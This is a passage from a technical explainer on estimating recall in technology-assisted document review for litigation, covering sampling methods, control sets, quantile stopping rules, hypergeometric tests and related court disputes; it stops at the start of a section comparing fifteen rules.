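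A simpler way to measure recall, usually called the direct method, is to draw documents at random from the whole corpus, read them until the sample contains enough relevant ones, and calculate the share of those that the search found. Dimm uses 400 relevant documents as the standard number. If the search found 300 of them, estimated recall is 75%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 70.5% to 79.2%.

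The difficulty is finding 400 relevant documents at random, which requires reading about 4,000 documents at a prevalence of 10% and about 40,000 at 1%. If the corpus in the running example holds 580 relevant documents, the direct method requires reading about 34,500 of the corpus's 50,000 documents. The 90 relevant documents already in hand can't reduce that reading, because the search found all of them and they would give a recall of 100%.

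Dimm proposes taking the sample in stages and stopping early when the answer is clear. For a dividing line of 75% recall, the reader starts with 25 random relevant documents. The search passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. If the result is in between, the reader repeats the test with 50 documents, then, if needed, with 100, 200 and finally 400. Dimm chose the limits so that repeated testing doesn't inflate the error. The search has at most a 2.5% chance of passing if its recall is below 70%, and at most a 2.5% chance of failing if its recall is above 80%. A search with 90% recall needs an average of about 50 relevant documents, which at 1% prevalence means reading about 5,000 documents instead of 40,000.

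### eRecall

A method called eRecall promised a bigger saving. It uses the formula

eRecall = (total relevant − relevant missed) / total relevant

and estimates the two quantities from separate samples. A sample of the whole corpus gives the total, and an elusion sample gives the number missed. Supporters of methods like this suggested samples of 385 documents each, in place of the thousands that the direct method needs. Dimm, in *eRecall*, argues that the saving disappears once both methods have to be equally certain.

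The problem is obvious with small samples. Suppose that 1% of a large corpus is relevant, the search has 75% recall, and the pile is nearly the whole corpus. On average, a corpus sample of 385 will contain about four relevant documents and a pile sample of 385 about one. With those counts, eRecall is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, which is correct. But if the corpus sample contains four and the pile sample contains none, as the latter will about 38% of the time, eRecall is 100%. If the pile sample contains two, eRecall is 50%. Dimm cites a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which methods of this kind, using 770 documents at 1% prevalence, were off by 25 percentage points or more.

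Larger samples reduce eRecall's error, but they also reduce the direct method's. The direct method has an advantage because it estimates both the numerator and denominator of recall from the same sample. If that sample contains unusually many relevant documents, the number found and the total both rise, and much of the error cancels. eRecall estimates the two numbers from different samples, so their errors are independent.

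The size of the penalty follows from a standard approximation for large samples when relevant documents are rare. Write R for recall, π for prevalence and n for the total number of documents read. The variance of the direct estimate is about

R(1 − R) / (nπ)

and the variance of eRecall, with the n documents divided between its two samples in the best way, is about

(1 − R)(1 + √(1 − R))² / (nπ)

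The second is never smaller than the first. At 75% recall it is three times as large, so a reviewer using eRecall would need to read three times as many documents to get the same precision. Dimm claims only that a correctly computed interval of plus or minus five points takes at least as large a sample with eRecall as with the direct method.

These criticisms don't apply to elusion sampling when somebody has read the whole retrieved set, because the number of relevant documents found is then known exactly. The same approximation gives a variance of R²(1 − R)/(nπ). At 75% recall, elusion sampling therefore offers a small saving, requiring about three-quarters as many documents to be read as the direct method.

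### Intervals that are wrong too often

Every estimate of recall needs an interval, usually computed with the normal approximation described in the previous section. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report that William Webber, in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that this method had poor coverage, meaning that its intervals can't be relied on to contain the true recall as often as their stated confidence level implies.

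If a sample of the pile contains no relevant documents, for example, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, for the same reason that the doctors' interval ran from zero to zero.

Webber's alternatives were also approximate. He designed them to have the right coverage on average over a range of situations, so the intervals could contain the true recall 98% of the time in one situation and 92% in another and still average 95%. That may be good enough for comparing search systems across many tasks, but it is less suitable for a lawsuit, where the parties have one corpus and don't know which situation they are in. He left one-sided lower bounds and guaranteed coverage for future work, and the two-pool bound provides both.

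### What lawyers ask for

No single recall figure counts as adequate in American discovery. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, which Bruce Hedin drafted in 2023, suggests 75% as a starting point. It describes this level as challenging but achievable, noting that seven of 53 submissions to one TREC task between 2008 and 2010 reached it. It also argues that the last quarter of the relevant documents usually adds little new information, because documents in a lawsuit repeat one another. It recommends checking this by reading the missed documents that turn up in the sample.

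Parties often use search terms to discard documents before the main review begins. For this step, the guidelines require a random sample of 400 kept documents and another of 6,000 discarded ones. Their rule of thumb is that the search terms should keep ten relevant documents for every relevant one they discard, which is a recall of 90.9%.

Hedin and Curtis don't require anyone to report that recall figure. Relevant documents are usually rare at this stage, so the margin of error would be large. They worry that parties would argue endlessly over sample sizes. They also worry that a party would collect fewer documents to raise the prevalence, and nobody would check what it left out.

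For the main review, the guidelines do call for a recall estimate, again with 400 documents from the positive side. The sample from the negative side grows as prevalence falls, from 2,230 documents at a prevalence of 10% or more to 12,050 at a prevalence below 1%. Even with 12,050, only half of the sample outcomes covered give a margin of error within ten percentage points. The largest margin is 56 points, which would extend the range past 100%, since every outcome covered has an estimated recall of at least 60%. This happens because the guidelines use the normal approximation, and it is a good reason to prefer an exact bound when relevant documents are rare.

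### Disputes over the figures

The guidelines describe a 2013 ruling in litigation over Biomet hip implants in which a percentage seems to have misled a judge. The defendant had used search terms to discard most of its documents, and sampling showed that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the discarded ones were relevant. The judge concluded that further review would find "a comparatively modest number" of additional documents. But the defendant had discarded about 15.6 million documents, so an estimated 85,800 to 207,480 of them were relevant, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant documents in the whole collection. The search terms had missed about a third of the relevant documents at the low end of both ranges and about 43% at the high end.

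A recall figure can also mislead if it covers only the last stage of the work. If search terms find 50% of the relevant documents and a later review finds 70% of those, the two stages together find 35% of all relevant documents. In 2021 the court in the Diisocyanates antitrust litigation required an estimate that covered both the search terms and the software-assisted review that followed.

More recent disputes are about whether an elusion sample is enough. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest argues that it isn't. He is writing about active learning, in which software keeps sending reviewers the documents it ranks highest and learns from their decisions. An elusion test leaves out relevant documents that a reviewer saw and wrongly rejected, and it counts all accepted documents as relevant.

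In Forrest's example, reviewers accept 250,000 of five million documents and reject 750,000, leaving four million unread. An elusion sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which suggests that there are 80,000 relevant documents among the unread and that recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Forrest then supposes that samples of 500 accepted and 500 rejected documents show that 90% of the accepted documents are relevant, as are 40% of the rejected ones. By these estimates, the reviewers correctly accepted 225,000 relevant documents and wrongly rejected 300,000, while another 80,000 went unread. Recall is then 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

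Most of that drop comes from assuming that reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected, which is a very high error rate. If they were wrong about 4%, recall would be about 67%, and the elusion test's estimate would be nine points too high instead of 39. But Forrest also cites a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, which used a real collection of 169,000 documents. In the five comparisons he quotes, the elusion method's recall estimates were 16 to 36 points higher than those from a sample that covered all the groups. In one comparison, the elusion estimate was 94% and the broader sample's was 65%.

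Forrest's preferred alternative comes from a 2018 order in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation, which Grossman wrote as special master. It samples 500 documents that reviewers accepted, 500 that they rejected and 2,000 that nobody read. National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024) explains that the protocol also requires blind reading. The protocol adds a third group to the two-pool design and detects reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's.

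In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Singh ordered the defendant in the Insulin Pricing litigation to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol, including a sample from the full set of documents. The defendant had proposed to validate its software with an elusion sample. Singh wrote that she was reluctant to force a party to adopt its opponent's methods, but found that the proposal risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Forrest reports that the court in the Uber passenger assault litigation also rejected an elusion-only plan. He has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he is not neutral, but the passages he quotes from the Insulin order support his account of it.

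### Validating review by language models

Lawyers have started to use language models to decide which documents are relevant. In the National Law Review article, Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron argue that these tools should get the same statistical validation as any other method. They point out that the Broiler Chicken protocol doesn't depend on how the documents were reviewed, so lawyers can use it unchanged with a language model. They also wrote, in November 2024, that no study had yet shown language models to be better at this task than established methods.

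A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, compared Relativity's generative tool with its older active-learning tool in a federal regulatory matter with few relevant documents. Reported recall for the active-learning tool was 100%, because its elusion sample contained no relevant documents. An expert then read a random sample of the full collection without knowing the earlier decisions and found 64% recall. The quoted passage attributes the 64% to the active-learning workflow, including the contract reviewers who labelled documents for it, but wording that Forrest inserted into the quotation makes it look like a result for the generative tool.

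Redgrave attributes the gap to reviewers wrongly rejecting relevant documents, which an elusion sample can't detect. Sampling error may also have affected both recall estimates. An elusion sample with no relevant documents gives an estimated recall of 100% whatever its size, but the lower bound could be far less. Forrest quotes no interval for the 64% either, and with few relevant documents in the collection, it could be wide.

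The first formula in this section requires an exact count of the relevant documents found. A party doesn't have that count if a language model labels every document and the party hands over the accepted ones without reading them. It would then have to sample the accepted documents as well as the rejected ones, and split the 5% error probability between the two bounds.

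## Control sets: a labelled sample set aside before the search

A control set is a random sample of the whole corpus, labelled before the search starts and kept hidden from it. At any later point, the share of the control set's relevant documents that the search has found is an estimate of recall. The validation samples in the previous section provide an estimate only at the end of a review.

In the running example, a reviewer draws 2,500 of the 50,000 documents at random, then reads and labels them all. If the corpus holds 580 relevant documents, about 29 of them will be in the control set. The search then runs without using these labels and returns its 1,000 documents. Suppose these include five of the 29 relevant control documents. Estimated recall is 5/29, or 17%, close to the true 16%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 6% to 36%. The other 2,471 control documents don't enter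 the calculation.

The arithmetic is the same as in the direct method. The advantage of labelling before the search is that the reader can't be influenced by knowing which documents the search rejected.

The team also has to decide what counts as finding a control document. Lewis and colleagues count it as found once the review has reached it, even if the reviewer then wrongly rejects it. A team that counts only the documents its reviewers accept will measure the reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's.

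### What a control set costs

A control set requires labelling as many documents as a direct-method sample of the same precision. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, estimate that a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 385 relevant documents, which means labelling about 38,500 documents if 1% of the corpus is relevant.

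At the 20 to 25 documents an hour that Oard and Webber report, reading the control set would take 1,540 to 1,925 hours. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, say that the reader may have to be a lawyer who bills $400 to $800 an hour. At those rates, the control set would cost between about $620,000 and $1.5 million before the search began.

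The figure of 385 assumes a recall of 50%, which requires the largest sample. If recall is near 80%, about 246 relevant documents give the same margin, but finding them still means labelling 24,600 documents. A much smaller control set is enough to expose a bad search. The 29 relevant documents in the example leave little doubt that recall is below 50%, although they are too few to show whether it is 10% or 30%.

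### What spoils a control set

Like an elusion sample, a control set no longer gives a reliable estimate once it influences the search. Suppose the searcher looks up the 24 relevant control documents that the search missed and adds their file numbers to the query. The search now finds all 29, so estimated recall is 100%, and the exact formula gives a lower bound of 90%. But the search has gained only those 24 documents, so it now finds 114 of the 580 relevant documents, and true recall is about 20%.

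Training the software on the control documents does the same damage less visibly, because the model learns to recognise the documents that will later be used to test it. People can cause the problem too, since someone who has just read 29 relevant documents will remember phrases from them when writing queries. In their experiments, Lewis and colleagues assume that different people read the control set and conduct the main review, and they count the cost of reviewing a document twice if it appears in both.

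A team that designs the search with separate labels, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require, avoids this problem but has to divide its labelling budget between training and testing. Bagdouri and colleagues point out that more training can reduce the testing needed, because a search that comfortably exceeds its target needs a smaller test to prove it. Early in training, labelling one more training document can shrink the required test by more than one document. Later, the search improves so slowly that each additional training document shrinks the test by less than one.

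A control set can also go out of date without anyone misusing it. Reviewers often refine their idea of relevance as they read, but the control labels, and so the recall estimate, are still based on the old criterion. The team can correct this by relabelling the whole control set, but relabelling only part of it can bias the estimate. Suppose a search has found 30 of 40 relevant control documents, and the team rechecks only the ten misses and decides that five are not relevant. Estimated recall rises from 75% to 30/35, or 86%. If the team had also applied the stricter criterion to the 30 found documents and rejected ten, the estimate would have been 20/25, or 80%.

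Dimm sees this as a reason to sample the whole corpus instead of the discard pile. If the reader of a whole-corpus sample becomes stricter, they count fewer found documents and fewer missed ones as relevant, and the effects on estimated recall partly cancel. In a sample of the discard pile, a stricter reader can only lower the count of missed documents, which makes the search look better.

In a lawsuit, files may keep arriving after the review has begun. A control set drawn in March can't measure how well the search handles files that arrive in June.

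### Stopping at the first good reading

Even if nobody tunes the search on the control set, repeatedly checking it can bias the result. Reviewers commonly estimate recall after every batch of documents and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example in which every document in the corpus is relevant and the target is 50% recall. True recall reaches the target when reviewers have read exactly half of the corpus, regardless of the order.

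Suppose there are ten control documents, all of them relevant. The team stops when it comes across the fifth, because estimated recall is then 5/10. Ten documents scattered at random through the reading order divide it into eleven stretches, which are equally long on average. The fifth control document comes at the end of the fifth stretch, so on average the team stops after reading 5/11 of the corpus. Average recall is 45.5%, not 50%. With n control documents (n being even) and N documents in the corpus, it is

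1/2 × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

which is below 50% unless the control set is the whole corpus.

The shortfall arises because the estimate moves in jumps while true recall rises steadily. The estimate stays at 50% from when the search finds the fifth control document until it finds the sixth, while true recall rises, on average, from 45.5% to 54.5%. A team that stops as soon as the estimate reaches its target stops at the start of such a stretch, when true recall is lowest.

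With 100 control documents, average recall is 49.5%, so the bias nearly disappears. But a team using this rule still misses the 50% recall target about 54% of the time, compared with about 62% with ten control documents.

Software that retrains its model between checks introduces a second source of bias. Each new version's measured score is somewhat too high or too low, and the first score to reach the target is more likely to be too high. *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues, 2013) is the usual citation for this effect. Bagdouri and colleagues complain that several products make the mistake "(too) easy" by displaying a graph of the test results as training proceeds.

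Their remedy, as with an elusion test, is to finish training first and then use a fresh random sample once. Biased estimates during training can't invalidate that final test, but they can lead a team to attempt it too early. To measure this effect, Bagdouri and colleagues trained software on Reuters news stories, 20 documents at a time, and scored it on F1, which combines recall and precision. After each step they estimated how large a final test the software would need for a 93% chance of passing. When they stopped training as soon as the total labelling appeared to fit a budget of 10,000 labels, only 79% of the final tests succeeded. A control set checked in the same way would have the same problem, though the size of the effect may differ because these estimates came from reusing the training documents.

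### Deciding in advance how many control documents to find

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by estimating the stopping point. In any review, recall first reaches 80% at one position in the reading order, which statisticians call a quantile. The relevant control documents are a random sample of all the relevant documents, so reviewers can estimate the quantile from those documents' positions.

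Their first rule is the Quantile Point Estimate Threshold, or QPET. With r relevant control documents and a recall target of t, it calculates

h = (r − 1) × t + 1

and ends the review at control document number h, rounding up if h is not a whole number. With ten control documents and a 50% target, h is 5.5, so the review ends at the sixth instead of the fifth. Average recall in the all-relevant example rises to 54.5%.

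In an example from Lewis and colleagues, with ten relevant control documents and a target of 80%, h is 8.2. The team finds the eighth of these documents at position 18,307 and the ninth at position 22,151. The estimated 80% position is a fifth of the way from the eighth to the ninth, at 19,076, and the true position is 19,072. The team has read 22,151 documents by the time it can make this estimate, because it needs the position of the ninth.

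QPET is a small correction that requires at most one extra control document, and sometimes none. With 11 control documents and an 80% target, h is exactly 9, so a team using QPET stops at the same point as one that stops at the first good reading. Average recall is then 9/12, or 75%, by the same argument about equal stretches. Even when QPET raises the average above the target, individual reviews can still fall short, as 38% do in the 50% example with ten control documents.

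The second rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound or QBCB, limits that risk to 5%. The smallest case for an 80% target has 14 relevant control documents, and the review continues until it has found all of them. Consider the position at which recall reaches 80%. Each control document has about an 80% chance of coming before it. The review stops too early only if all 14 do, and the chance of that is

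0.8^14 ≈ 0.044

or 4.4%. So if the review has found all 14, recall is at least 80% at 95% confidence. Thirteen would not be enough, because 0.8^13 is about 5.5%.

The calculation is the same as for a clean elusion sample, with missed documents in place of relevant ones. A 90% target requires at least 29 relevant control documents, a 95% target at least 59, and a 99% target at least 299.

With more control documents than the minimum, the review can end before it has found them all. The rule is to choose the smallest j for which

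P(j or more of the r control documents come before the target position) ≤ 0.05

using binomial probabilities, and to stop at the jth. With 22 relevant control documents and an 80% target, j is 21, so the review can leave one unfound. With 30, it can leave two.

The team can check the count as often as it likes because it fixed j in advance and only one event ends the review. For the same reason, Lewis and colleagues can calculate ordinary exact intervals from the share found at the end without bias from repeated checking. If the review stops at 28 of 30 relevant control documents, for example, the one-sided 95% bounds on recall are 80.5% and 98.8%. A larger control set lowers the upper bound, but the guarantee remains "at least 80%" whether there are 14 relevant control documents or 457. *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and Noel, 2023)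 uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals designed to all be correct at once, for teams that want a valid interval every time they look.

QBCB doesn't depend on how the review chooses its documents. Lawyers can mix software rankings with keyword searches and tips from witnesses, as long as the control set doesn't influence the choice. The rule can also set a cutoff in an existing ranking. The next section covers methods that sample the unread documents during the review.

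### The Target rule

Cormack and Grossman had already proposed a rule of this kind in 2016, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*. Someone draws documents at random until they have ten relevant ones. These ten are kept hidden from the search, and the review continues until it has found them all. They prove that recall is then at least 70% at 95% confidence. When 1% of documents are relevant, the rule requires reading about 1,000 extra documents, compared with 38,500 to estimate recall within five percentage points.

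Lewis and colleagues agree that the guarantee is valid and show that it is stronger than claimed. The original proof in effect uses the rule of three, which gives a loose bound for a sample as small as ten. Under the exact formula, finding all ten guarantees recall of about 74%, and finding all of a sample of nine would have been enough to guarantee 70%.

Cormack and Grossman tested the rule on 555 topics from eight test collections. It reached 70% recall for at least 96% of the topics in each of seven collections, but for only 89% of the 249 topics in the eighth. Chance is unlikely to explain a result that far below 95%. The proof covers every ranking that is independent of the ten documents, so some condition of the proof probably failed in that experiment.

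When relevant documents are scarce, the rule may require reading most of the corpus to find ten at random, and Cormack and Grossman report that total effort approached the size of the collection. Lewis and colleagues also object to requiring a search to find every control document, because one labelling mistake can have large consequences. If one of the ten isn't really relevant, a good search will probably rank it near the bottom, and the review can't end until it reaches that document.

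### Why a larger control set can be cheaper

The smallest valid control set takes the least labelling, but it often makes the review itself much longer. In the all-relevant example, guaranteeing 50% recall with ten control documents means that a QBCB review can't stop until it reaches the ninth, which happens on average after 82% of the corpus. With 100 control documents, it can stop at the 59th, which it reaches on average after 58%. In a corpus of 50,000 documents, labelling 90 more control documents would save reviewers from reading about 11,700 documents.

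That example requires unrealistically little labelling, because every document drawn is relevant. The table below shows the choice for an 80% target at 1% prevalence. The first two columns and the last come from Lewis and colleagues, and the third is calculated by multiplication.

| Relevant control documents | Number the review must find | Documents to label at 1% prevalence | 95% upper bound on recall when the review stops |
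|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 2,200 | 99.8% |
| 30 | 28 | 3,000 | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 5,000 | 96.0% |
| 129 | 111 | 12,900 | 90.8% |
| 457 | 380 | 45,700 | 86.0% |

Every row guarantees at least 80% recall, but the rows differ in how far the review may overshoot. Overshooting can mean reviewing many more documents, because the last relevant ones are usually far apart in the ranking. The extra recall may also be unwelcome. Lewis and colleagues remark that a litigant who would rather hand over nothing, but must hand over 80% of the relevant documents, gains nothing by handing over 90%.

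Adding relevant documents to the control set does not always help. With 21, the review must still find all of them, so it will tend to run longer than with 14. With 22, it can stop with one unfound. That allowance stays at one from 23 to 29, so each addition in that range adds labelling work and tends to lengthen the review. With 30, the review can stop with two unfound.

Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 Reuters news stories, using nine subject categories that varied in how common they were and how hard they were for software to recognise. For each category, the software started from one relevant story and ranked the rest in batches of 200, learning from each batch. Lewis and colleagues then drew 100 random control sets of each size and recorded the total review effort, including labelling the control set, needed to reach 80% recall under QBCB.

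In one category of medium frequency and difficulty, the largest of the 100 reviews covered 14 times as many documents with 14 relevant control documents as with 30. In a common but difficult category, one review whose control set had 14 relevant documents ran until batch 759 of 805 and covered 152,324 documents in total, nearly the whole collection. For that category, the largest review was smallest when the control set had 129 relevant documents.

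The exception was the category for Algeria. Only 0.24% of the stories belonged to it, so each relevant control document required labelling about 410 others. The software found every relevant story within 32 batches, or 6,400 documents. Going from 14 to 30 relevant control documents would have meant labelling about 6,600 extra documents, more than the entire review, so the minimum of 14 was the best choice.

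For most categories, a larger control set reduced the worst cost of the 100 reviews, and Lewis and colleagues name two where it also reduced the median. This is a narrower result than the claim in the paper's abstract that spending more on sampling lowers total cost "in almost all scenarios". The experiments also used only one ranking per category, so the 14-fold difference shows what can happen but shouldn't be taken as typical. A team has good reason to label more than the minimum if it can't risk a review several times longer than planned, but probably not if it is looking for something very rare with software that finds it easily.

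### A control set with no relevant documents

All of these methods need relevant documents in the control set. If it has none, estimated recall is 0/0 whether the search was excellent or returned nothing.

The sample still puts an upper bound on prevalence. If 300 documents drawn from the 50,000 in the running example are all irrelevant, the exact 95% upper bound is 495 relevant documents in the whole corpus. For a searcher who wants to claim that no document says X, this amounts to a slightly less efficient elusion test.

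A larger control set is unlikely to help that searcher. If ten documents in the corpus say X, a control set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and no control set could contain the 14 needed to certify 80% recall. If the absence claim is true, there are no relevant documents to draw. Testing whether the search could have found such a document then requires adding artificial ones to the corpus, which a later section covers.

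## Deciding when to stop reading

In many active-learning reviews, the team reads down a ranking that the software keeps updating, without setting a cutoff in advance. Relevant documents turn up often at first and then become rarer. When the team stops, the unread documents become the discard pile.

A team with a control set can use the quantile rules from the previous section to decide when to stop. Teams without one often estimate the number of relevant documents from an early sample or stop after a long run of irrelevant ones, but neither rule is reliable.

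### Estimating the total from an early sample

Under the first rule, the team reads a random sample to estimate how many relevant documents the corpus holds. It then reads down the ranking until it has found, say, 95% of that number. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives an example with a corpus of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000.

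On average the sample contains 25 relevant documents, which gives the correct estimate of 500. If it contains 24, the estimate is 480, and the team stops after finding 456, a recall of 91%. If it contains 28, the estimate is 560. The team then looks for 532 relevant documents when only 500 exist, so it reads the whole corpus.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that 48% of samples lead to a recall below 95% and 29% save no work. The remaining 23% reach the target and save some reading. The 29% appears to exclude samples with exactly 27 relevant documents, which would make the team look for 513. Including them raises the figure to about 37%, and the rule then works only if the sample contains 25 or 26 relevant documents, which happens about 16% of the time.

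A larger sample doesn't help much, because the estimate must fall between 500 and 526. A lower estimate stops the review too early, and a higher one means reading everything. Using a 95% upper bound instead would be safe, but it would nearly always be above 526.

### Stopping after a run of irrelevant documents

The second rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, often 50, 100 or 200. A long run suggests that few relevant documents remain, but the rule doesn't account for how many documents are still unread or how many relevant ones the team has found.

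If a run of 50 were a random sample of the 49,000 unread documents in the running example, the exact formula would bound elusion at 5.8%, or about 2,850 missed documents. A run of 200 would still allow about 730. The documents in a real run come from the top of the remaining list, so they should be stronger evidence than a random sample if the ranking is good, but the team doesn't know whether it is.

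Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated reviews of 21 collections whose documents people had already labelled. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed a 95% recall target in 39% of simulations. Stopping after 200 in a row was also unreliable. Callaghan and colleagues report that the 5th percentile of recall was as low as 53% when stopping after 50 in a row. They add that some cutoff would suit each review, but the team can't know it in advance.

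Part of the trouble is that relevant documents don't thin out smoothly. In simulations that Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, the software often found nothing new for a stretch and then began finding relevant documents again. They suspect it had been stuck on one kind of relevant document before it came across another. A run-length rule stops the reading at the first long gap, even if more relevant documents would have followed.

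### The hypergeometric test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a test that takes account of both the unread documents and the relevant ones already found. It works like this:

1. Choose a recall target t and a confidence level, for example 95% for both.
2. Read down the ranking for a while, then stop following it. Let a be the number of relevant documents found so far and N the number still unread.
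3. Read the unread documents in random order. After n of them, let k be the number that were relevant.
4. State the null hypothesis that recall is still below t, counting the k new finds. Calculate the smallest number of relevant documents, K, that the N unread ones could have held for this to be true:

   K = (a + k)/t − a + 1, rounded down

5. Calculate the chance that a random sample would contain so few relevant documents if there were K of them:

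   p = P(k or fewer relevant documents in n draws from N, of which K are relevant)

6. If p is below 5%, reject the null hypothesis and stop. Otherwise read more documents and repeat from step 4.

The probability in step 5 comes from the hypergeometric distribution, also used in the section on elusion sampling to bound the number of missed documents. Using the smallest possible K is cautious because it gives the highest p that the null hypothesis allows. If there were more than K relevant documents, finding only k would be even less likely.

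One of the 21 collections, Proton Beam, has 4,108 documents, 240 of them relevant. In one simulated review, recall reached 95% with 228 relevant documents found and 3,369 documents unread. If random sampling began at that point, K would be 228/0.95 − 228 + 1, or 13, and the test would end the review if none of the first 690 or so sampled documents were relevant. But 12 relevant documents remain, so the reader would probably find two or three in a sample that size. Each find raises K. With two finds, K is 15 and the reader has to read about 1,220 documents.

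With a poor ranking, the team finds relevant documents slowly and saves little work, but the test is no more likely to stop the review too early.

The team still has to decide when to switch from ranked reading to random sampling. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen treat the most recent documents as if they were a random sample. Their software calculates p for the last document, the last two, the last three and so on, back to the start of the review, and takes the lowest value. When that value falls below about 0.5, the team switches to random sampling.

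They also tried this calculation, which they call ranked quasi-sampling, as a separate stopping rule, ending the review when the lowest p falls below 5%. Unlike random sampling, it assumes that the documents the software chose were at least as likely to be relevant as those it left. If so, finding few relevant documents among the chosen documents is at least as strong evidence that few remain as the calculation implies.

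Each version ran 100 times on each collection, with a target of 95% recall at 95% confidence. The random-sampling version missed the target in 3.29% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. The quasi-sampling version missed it in 0.95% and saved 17%. It can save more because it uses documents the team has read anyway. The early-sample rule missed the target in 39.67% of runs, and the most common saving was zero.

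### When relevant documents are rare

The test requires a lot of reading when a corpus contains few relevant documents. The Radjenovic collection, for example, has 5,999 documents, of which 47 are relevant. In one run the software found 45 of the 47 within the first 970 documents. Recall was above 95%, but the team had no way of knowing that only two of the 5,029 unread documents were relevant.

The formula gives a K of 3, so the test has to rule out three or more relevant documents among the 5,029. That takes a random sample of about 3,180 documents with no relevant ones in it, which is more than three times the number read to find the 45. If the sample contains one of the two remaining relevant documents, it has to be larger. In Proton Beam, the test has to rule out 13 or more, and a sample of 690 can do that.

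When a search has found nothing, a and k are both zero and K is 1 whatever the recall target, so the test has to rule out even a single relevant document. In the running example, that requires reading as many documents as an elusion test, 46,550.

### Checking the test after every document

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they haven't dealt formally with repeated testing, although the reader recalculates p after every document. They consider this a minor concern in practice. In a simulation of six scenarios with a million random samples, reviews that began sampling below the target stopped too early between 4.8% and 5.2% of the time.

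The error can be larger when the numbers are small. Suppose the search in the running example has found its 90 relevant documents, the pile holds 13 more, and the target is 90% recall. The reader needs to find three of the 13 to reach the target. The reader could stop too early after finding none, one or two, and each of these errors becomes possible at a different point in the sampling. If the reader checks after every document, the total probability of stopping too early is about 7.5%.

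Quasi-sampling adds another problem because it searches for the starting point that gives the lowest p. Its low miss rate in the simulations suggests that good rankings more than make up for this, but nobody has proved that they always do. A team that wants the full guarantee can fix the size of a final random sample in advance and test once.

### Reading likely documents more often

Switching to random sampling late in a review means reading many documents that are unlikely to be relevant. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, combine the two stages by drawing documents at random throughout the review, but drawing highly ranked ones more often. In each round, the chance of drawing the document at rank r from a list of N is proportional to log(N/r). In a list of 1,000, the document at rank 10 is therefore between six and seven times as likely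 to be drawn as the one at rank 500.

Simply scaling up the number of relevant documents in such a sample would give far too high a total, because the sample favours the top of the list. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by weighting each relevant document by one divided by its chance of having been read:

estimated total = sum of 1/π over the relevant documents read

where π is the document's chance of entering the sample at some point in the review. A relevant document with a 5% chance counts as 20, since on average 19 others like it went unread.

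Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 documents. Each of the top 100 has a 50% chance of being read, and each of the other 900 has a 5% chance. The reader finds 20 relevant documents in the first group and two in the second. The estimated total is

20/0.5 + 2/0.05 = 40 + 40 = 80

The estimate is right on average because each relevant document adds 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, which averages to one. But the estimate from a single sample can be far off. Finding one relevant document in the lower group instead of two would have made the estimate 60, and finding three would have made it 100. If each document enters the sample independently, the estimated standard deviation is about 28.

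Li and Kanoulas recalculate the estimate after every round. Under their cautious rule, the review stops when the number of relevant documents found, divided by the target recall, is at least the estimated total plus one standard deviation. In the example, the target is 90% and 22/0.9 is about 24, far below 108, so the review continues.

On three sets of medical reviews, the cautious rule came close to the target on average but often fell short. With a target of 90%, average recall was between 88% and 89%, and the rule reached the target in only 39% to 60% of the reviews in each set. With a target of 100%, it found every relevant document in at least 97% of the reviews in each set, but this required reading 63% to 66% of the documents.

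At the lower targets, the method underestimated the total number of relevant documents. Li and Kanoulas attribute this mainly to the rarity of relevant documents, which makes early estimates fluctuate. Checking after every round makes the underestimation worse, for the reason given in the previous section. Their proof that the estimator is unbiased doesn't cover stopping points chosen this way. It also treats the sampling probabilities as fixed, although the software sets them using labels from earlier rounds.

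### Modelling the rate of finds

Another approach fits a curve to the rate at which relevant documents turn up and extends it over the unread part of the ranking. Sneyd and Stevenson proposed a rule of this kind in 2019. It uses a point process, a statistical model of events scattered along a line, where the line is the ranking, each event is a relevant document, and the rate of events varies along the ranking.

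Suppose the first thousand documents in a long ranking contain 40 relevant ones, the second thousand 20 and the third thousand 10. If the number keeps halving with every thousand, the unread documents should contain 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which adds up to about 10. The team has found 70, so its estimated recall is 70/80, or 87.5%.

The usual model, a Poisson process, also describes how much the number is likely to vary. If the average is 10, there is a 95% chance that the number is at most 15, which would put recall at 82% or more. This calculation does not account for error in fitting the curve, but a fuller one would.

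These rules need no extra sample. But they depend on the kind of assumption that the labels already collected can't test (see the section on elusion sampling). If the software has missed a whole group of relevant documents that use different vocabulary, the rate at which reviewers find relevant documents will fall just as it would if those documents didn't exist.

### Fifteen rules compared

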